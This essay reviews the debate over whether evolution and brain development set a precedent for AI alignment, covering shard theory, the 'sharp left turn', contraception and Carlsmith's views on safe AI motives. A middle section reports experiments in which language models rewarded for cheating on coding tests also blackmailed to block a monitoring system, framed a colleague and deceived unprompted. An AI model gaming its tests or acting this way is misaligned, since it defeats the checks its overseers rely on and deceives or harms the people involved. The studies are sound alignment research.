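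His post *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* uses the same model to explain why parents have little lasting effect. A child who enjoys defiant thoughts might get an inner reward for them 3,000 times a day, each time at the right moment. Parental praise comes a few times a day, sometimes for the wrong thing, and the child may not like it. As people change jobs, friends and cities, they try other ways of living and settle into those their own reward functions favour.

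Pope answered more briefly. He guessed that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values, and said that shard theory is about how they do so. Miller had objected that if genes cannot "scan" a brain for the concept of death, they could not build a spine or a heart either. But genes reliably build spines, while young children may have no concept of death for genes to find. Byrnes also suspects that some cultures have two separate concepts of death.

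The heritability figures therefore do little to weaken the genome argument. Miller himself writes that behaviour genetics explains variation in traits, not how those traits develop. The figures do count against any version of shard theory in which everyone inherits the same few rewards. Miller later objected instead that shard theory doesn't use the question evolutionary psychologists ask first, which is what problem a preference evolved to solve. That is a fair criticism of how Pope and Turner choose their hypotheses.

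### How crude the rewards are

Byrnes estimates that a description of the reward circuits might run to thousands of lines of pseudocode, so he would not have called them "crude". Describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions of lines. Genes that affect a person's sense of beauty may contribute to their liking the Charles River, and so may a first kiss on its banks, but nobody has a gene for liking that particular river.

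The difference matters most for social values. CHAI's friendship example depends on a smile, which a simple visual detector might pick up. But Byrnes had already looked beyond faces and voices, because people who are both deaf and blind still have social emotions. He also thinks that learning is continuous, so if kindness depended on childhood praise alone, it should fade when the praise stops. Something inborn must keep rewarding it, and he thinks this requires specific circuits for social instincts. He admits that scientists have not yet identified a reward function that would make even a defiant thought pleasant.

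If he is right, juice is a misleadingly easy example. An AI developer who copied the learning process and gave it a few simple rewards could get a system that wants things in the world but has no concern for people.

A reader of Pope's work made a related objection, that a process that happened to produce human values once might produce something quite different the next time, because nothing was aiming at human values. Turner replied that neither he nor Pope proposes to rerun evolution, and that he doubts the process is so fragile. He asked the reader to imagine a version of themselves who grew up with the inborn rewards for small fluffy animals and scuttling spiders swapped, and suggested that the two would mostly get along. They probably would, but the example changes one reward in an otherwise human brain, and an AI would differ in nearly everything else as well.

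One advantage developers have is that they can choose the rewards. Byrnes thinks they would eventually get an aligned AI if they could see its innermost thoughts perfectly and reward it only when those thoughts were what they wanted. Parents can't see their children's thoughts this way, and in practice developers mostly reward results.

### What a rewarded cheat learns

Experiments on language models show what can happen when developers reward only results. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model earned its reward by passing the tests, and its instructions hinted that it could cheat by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into the code. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking.

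Jose and Stastny repeated the training five times and then looked for misconduct unrelated to code. An automated auditor put the models through 101 scenarios and scored them on eight measures, such as unprompted deception. In two further tests, of 100 trials each, a model could use blackmail to block a new monitoring system, or frame a colleague to expand its own role at a trading firm. The average of all ten scores rose as the models learned to cheat, and the five runs finished between 0.25 and 0.36.

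In another condition, the instructions added that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. These models cheated too, but their misconduct scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Both conditions used the same reward, so the reward alone cannot have determined how the models learned to behave elsewhere.

Under shard theory we would expect this result, because a reward strengthens both an act and the thinking behind it. But Jose and Stastny suggest more specifically that the reward activated a link between cheating and bad character, which the model had presumably learned from the text it was first trained on. A baby reaching for juice hasn't learned anything from text, so the result is weak evidence about how human values begin.

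They also tried to change the link in advance by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged, but its scores after the same reward training were worse, between 0.37 and 0.55 over four runs. When the documents instead invented a link between reward hacking and consequentialist ethics, models that learned to cheat gave more consequentialist answers, as intended. A learner's existing associations with an act can therefore matter as much as the reward, which supports the worry about copying human rewards into a very different system.

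Other researchers have found that cheating spreads less to other misconduct. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found that several open models cheated consistently but misbehaved inconsistently in other situations. One small model framed the colleague in 65% of trials, yet averaged only 12.8% across the tests. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained two larger models on a wider range of tasks and let them discover the cheats. They found almost no wider misconduct, even after telling the models during training that cheating was evil. Their best guess is that the models learned a set of tricks for familiar situations.

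A toolkit like that looks much like a set of shards. But shard theory is consistent with both the broad and the narrow result, and it doesn't yet predict which one a given course of training will produce.

A 2025 experiment, *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, came closer to testing the mechanism. The researchers encouraged GPT-4o-mini to cheat on coding problems, kept 146 honest solutions, and trained the model on those without the encouragement. The model then cheated more often. About a third of the honest solutions came with reasoning that stated an intention to pass the tests, and the training had apparently reinforced that reasoning along with the answers. Turner took the result as support for his view that reward strengthens the computations behind an act. One commenter cautioned that training on written reasoning will make the model write it more often but may not strengthen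 the hidden computation that first produced it, because a different computation might produce the same words more easily. Shard theory depends on which hidden computations reward strengthens, and the experiment did not measure them.

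## Does the brain count as a precedent for AI alignment?

People who say that evolution solved alignment may mean that humans serve genetic fitness, that the cortex serves innate drives, or that people usually grow up with values others can live with. Each claim involves a different overseer and a different test of success, so one could be true while another is false.

| Claim | Overseer | Overseen system | Test of success |
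|---|---|---|---|
| Humans serve genetic fitness | Natural selection, treated as if it were a designer | Whole human beings | They do what spreads their genes |
| The cortex serves innate drives | The older brain, which supplies drives and rewards | The learning cortex | It still satisfies the drives as it becomes more capable |
| People have values others can live with | Parents, neighbours and institutions | Each person as they grow up | Others are safe around them, even when nobody is watching |

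SquirrelInHell's post is about the cortex and its drives, but most of the later dispute has been about genetic fitness, where both sides can cite birth rates.

### Humans and genetic fitness

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, LessWrong contributor Jacob Cannell (2023) measures evolution's success by how many copies exist of the genes that define a species. He scores humans more than 10,000 times higher than a typical great ape species. He argues that if clever brains tended to abandon reproduction, there should be ruins left by other intelligent species that died out soon after developing technology, and he knows of none. But there would also be no ruins if hardly any species had ever become that intelligent, so their absence is weak evidence.

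One commenter objected to the measure itself. Natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, which can happen while the species shrinks. Suppose a gene gives its carriers slightly more offspring than their neighbours, but each copy slightly reduces the number of offspring everyone has. The gene will spread through the whole population, even if it drives the species extinct. A gene with the opposite effects will disappear, although it would have made the species more numerous.

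Cannell replied that selection also acts on groups and species, and that he only needs a measure on which humans aren't a failure. A critic answered that one could declare any extreme result of a search to be its goal, which would make misalignment impossible by definition. The critic has the better case, because a population of eight billion shows that intelligence hasn't been bad for human genes so far, but doesn't show that humans pursue what selection favours.

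Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, treats the same history as a warning. His *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) predicts a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities begin to work far outside the situations it trained on but its alignment does not. Early humans ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and they could not have reasoned about genetic fitness. Their descendants can reason about it, and they reached the Moon without any selection for rocket engineering. Yet they didn't start eating and having sex for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

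Soares thinks abilities generalize further than alignment because a learner can pick up the same lessons about thinking accurately from many different tasks. A learner that keeps improving therefore tends to arrive at the same general skills, but nothing comparable pulls its goals towards the ones its makers intended.

Contraception is the standard test case, but not a clear one. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala (2023) points out that people limited their families long before modern contraceptives. The Ache, foragers in Paraguay, disposed of about a fifth of their children. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births during one period of fieldwork ended in infanticide. Foragers also tend to have fewer children than farmers, who can put children to work. Sotala concludes that evolution gave people several desires, including separate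 desires for sex and for children, and a way of weighing them that depends on circumstances. In a 2022 study he cites, 22% of people neither had nor wanted children, so most people still had children or wanted them.

This refutes the simple story that people had children only because sex led to them, but it does not show that modern choices serve fitness. A commenter on Sotala's essay replied that the old drives persist but now produce fewer and fewer children, which is the pattern Soares describes. Byrnes adds, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), that if people explicitly wanted to maximise their fitness, they would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor.

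One of Cannell's readers expected selection to correct the fall in births, because groups with many children, such as the Amish, will make up a larger share of later generations. That may well happen, but selection would correct the population by replacing it, without changing the desires of the people who use contraception now. An AI developer would need a way to correct a system that is already running, or the power to replace it.

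### Whether fitness was ever the goal

Sotala also questions whether evolution ever selected for fitness as such. He imagines breeding 100 moths for light colour. All the moths with two copies of the "light" gene variant breed, as do three-quarters of those with one copy and half of those with none. If each breeding moth passes on 100 gene copies, the light variant's share rises from 60% to 67.5% in one generation. Each light copy leaves 45 copies on average, and each dark copy leaves 32.5. These averages are the variants' fitnesses, but the breeder was selecting for pale moths, and fitness only measures how strongly that selection favoured each variant.

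In the wild, the trait that selection favours can change. English peppered moths became darker when factories blackened the cities, and lighter again when pollution fell. On this view, selection gave people particular traits that they still have, such as caring about their children. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes the related point that evolution has no goals, so anyone who compares it with a developer has to imagine a goal for it.

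The commenter who had raised falling birth rates answered that a breeder can choose a colour first and then decide which moths survive. In the wild, a colour spreads only because it helps moths survive and reproduce, so survival and reproduction are closer than any colour to what natural selection consistently favours.

In reply, Sotala accepted a weak version of the argument from evolution but rejected a strong one. The weak version is that a drive keeps operating after circumstances change, even if it no longer has the effect that made selection favour it. An AI that pursues the intended goal in one setting may therefore not do so in another. The strong version is that the AI's behaviour in the new setting will probably become unrecognisable.

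His critic thought the weak version was worrying enough, because broad drives such as curiosity and altruism don't prescribe particular actions. People had these drives throughout their history, and then, almost instantly by evolutionary standards, the same drives led them to eradicate smallpox, so behaviour can change greatly without any new motive. But a well-meaning overseer would also have wanted smallpox eradicated, so a large change need not be bad.

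Soares and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, returned to evolution in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default. One of their examples is sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener. They argue that nobody who knew only that selection favours fitness could have predicted that people would invent and eat it, and they expect a superintelligent AI's goals to be just as hard to predict.

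The philosopher Will MacAskill objected that AI developers have advantages that evolution lacked. They can test an AI in many deliberately difficult situations, shape an individual mind in detail, examine it with interpretability tools and train away any general desire for power. A defender of the book replied that the comparison is only meant to show that the link between training and goals is complicated. The book's pessimistic conclusion also depends on other claims, such as the claim that some problems will appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built other AIs. The methods MacAskill lists are most useful against problems that appear during testing, but the book's case depends heavily on problems that appear later.

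Another difference is that evolution could not attach a motive to the concept of fitness, because humans had no such concept. Yudkowsky himself notes, in an essay on Read the Sequences, an online edition of his writings, that no brain represented natural selection until less than two centuries ago. Language models learn early in training what people mean by honesty and helpfulness. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that such concepts are therefore more likely to shape an AI's motives, although an AI could understand honesty without caring about it. Developers may have an easier version of the problem that genes faced in attaching drives to learned concepts.

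### Evolution and AI training

Even if humans broke away from fitness, AI training may not include the process that caused this. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes evolution as two processes running at very different speeds. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection adjusts the genome once. In most species, everything an animal has learned is lost when it dies, but humans began to pass some of it on through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

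Pope argues that this explains the sudden rise in human abilities, and that AI training has no similar reserve of wasted learning to release. To repeat evolution's result, a developer would have to create an inner learner whose goals leave out human values, give it about a billion times more optimisation power than the process that built it, and let it run unsupervised. He compares evolution to a car maker whose cars explode because it used landmines as hubcaps, and argues that other car makers can learn almost nothing from it.

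He also denies that contraception shows a trained system misbehaving in a new environment. He argues that a modern person's brain learns from modern experience, so ancestral and modern people are two separate training runs. That seems right for ice cream, which most people have eaten since childhood, but it is less convincing when adults take up a technology invented during their lifetime.

Byrnes had rejected the analogy two years earlier, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broad abilities like a person's.) Under the analogy, an automated search finds the AI's algorithm, does most of the design, and leaves a finished system that no longer needs the search. Byrnes expected engineers to design the learning algorithm themselves, as they had with every well-known one. Automated search works well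 for things like image classifiers, which are very complicated but take little compute to run, whereas learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and rest on fairly simple principles. He therefore prefers to compare the genome with the programmers' code and a lifetime of learning with the AI's training.

The worry about alignment remains even if a deliberate designer replaces evolution. In his 2025 review of the dispute, Byrnes imagines such a designer, Ev, who wants humans to have high genetic fitness. She writes their learning algorithm and innate drives 100,000 years ago, tests them in Africa, and returns in 2025. People still like sweet food and sex, but they also take Ozempic because they dislike the hunger she gave them, use hormonal birth control, and satisfy their urge to explore by playing video games indoors. Ev would certainly be surprised, though whether she would be pleased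 depends on exactly what she wanted.

Ev's story is also a good test of whether the cortex serves innate drives, and the result is mixed. A person exploring a video game is satisfying the drive to explore, even if this doesn't improve their reproductive fitness. A person taking Ozempic is weakening one drive to serve other drives, which is closer to an AI tampering with its overseer. Byrnes thinks cultures tend to find increasingly direct ways to trigger innate drives. This has mostly not happened with social instincts so far because technology offers poor substitutes for other people, but he worries that AI companions will change that.

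Developers can keep watching their AIs, whereas Ev stayed away for 100,000 years. Byrnes agrees that this difference matters a great deal, but he doubts whether close supervision can continue once AIs make discoveries by themselves, judge which ideas make sense, and build on them. Each discovery would create options that did not exist during training.

Geoffrey Miller, who criticised shard theory over heritability, is more hopeful about learning from biology. He treats the genes as the overseer and the brain as the much faster and cleverer system they build. If the genes specify the wrong rewards, learning makes the mistake worse. For example, an early animal that found it rewarding to approach large creatures with sharp teeth would have learned to approach them more effectively, making it more likely to be eaten.

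Miller cites a 1991 simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman. Each creature had one network that chose actions and another that evaluated situations. Its genes fixed the evaluations, and learning adjusted the actions to match. The first generations had mostly harmful evaluations, and selection took many generations to produce good ones.

Animals have many specific drives and no single measure of success, so Miller suggests dividing AI alignment into narrower problems. Defending an AI against cyber-attacks might resemble immunity, and training a robot to look after children might resemble how human groups share childcare. He calls his essay half-baked, and these parallels are still far from being engineering methods.

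### Trials, records and extinct ancestors

Miller also thinks the history of brains should make developers cautious. He argues that quadrillions of animals failed because they learned the wrong things, and that humanity can't risk failures on that scale with AI. A commenter on the 2017 post had similarly argued that brains changed slowly enough for rare problems to show up before a new feature spread, whereas competition pushes AI developers to move faster.

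Byrnes replied to Miller that evolution solves every problem by trial and error, including those an engineer would find easy. The number of evolution's failures therefore doesn't indicate how hard alignment is. An optimistic comment on the 2017 post argued that if something as stupid as evolution had almost solved alignment, humans should find it much easier. The same reasoning weakens this argument, because evolution also solves problems that engineers find very hard.

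Developers can also choose which systems to keep, as animal breeders do. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) distinguishes breeding, in which people control selection and reproduction, from open ecosystems, in which they control neither. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks that if people were bred for friendliness, they would probably remain friendly across the present range of human behaviour. He thinks that with careful breeders, the process might fail only when abilities far exceeded those of current humans. One reader objected that breeders could not test how their subjects would behave with absolute power, because a real test would be too dangerous and a clever subject would not believe a fake one.

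The commenter who raised the question of speed also pointed out that nobody left a written explanation of how the arrangement works. The best reply is that researchers can study the brain itself, and can try to work out what the hypothalamus does without knowing each step by which it evolved. Byrnes spends most of his time looking for reward circuitry that would produce an aligned AI, though he accepts that there may be no good solution.

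Other readers found it ominous that humanity's direct ancestors are extinct. If those species were the overseers, their successors replaced them, which is what many people fear AI will do to us. But in SquirrelInHell's story the overseer is the older part of the brain, which every living person still has and which the cortex can't survive without. This answers the objection, but it also weakens the comparison, because an AI might not need its makers. Miller notes that before an AI could do without people, it would need an industrial system that could maintain itself without them.

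### Living with other people's values

Most people can live together, and Carlsmith notes that humans aren't trying to wipe each other out even though they don't share one another's values perfectly. This is the most encouraging form of the precedent because it requires only tolerable values.

Good behaviour among people may depend on a balance of power. People have roughly similar abilities, rely on one another and punish those who cheat or attack. A much more capable AI might face none of these limits, so the ordinary behaviour of adults is weak evidence of how it would behave. The best reply is that people are often kind even when nobody could catch them being cruel. In Byrnes's account of drives, innate social rewards help explain this kindness, and an AI would need some equivalent.

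Commenters on the 2017 post argued over how close an AI's values would have to be to human ones. One expected AIs from human environments to have roughly human values, and thought this would be good enough because people's values are only roughly alike. Another replied that values are fragile, since a machine that wanted everyone to be happy might graft smiles onto their faces, and that even a person with roughly normal values should not control the world's nuclear weapons. The first commenter answered that nuclear war would be impossible if one person owned all the weapons, and that life under such a person would still be bearable for most people.

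The example of the smiles applies poorly to current language models, which understand happiness far better than the example assumes. The question about nuclear weapons is harder to dismiss because it concerns power rather than understanding. Some dictators with recognisably human values have made life unbearable for millions of people.

Carlsmith accepts that a powerful AI with slightly wrong long-term goals could create a world with almost nothing that people value. But he would avoid giving AIs such goals and instead have them follow instructions and refuse any chance to seize power or resist shutdown. An AI has to refuse only in the dangerous situations it actually meets, so some strangeness in its other motives may be tolerable. He compares this to an image classifier that is reliable enough to use even though it makes mistakes no human would make. He still thinks that if AIs are smarter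 than humans and have alien motives, depending on them to turn down power would be extremely dangerous.

People are a poor model for this kind of safety because they generally resist death and attempts to rewrite their values, whereas the AI Carlsmith describes would have to accept shutdown and correction.
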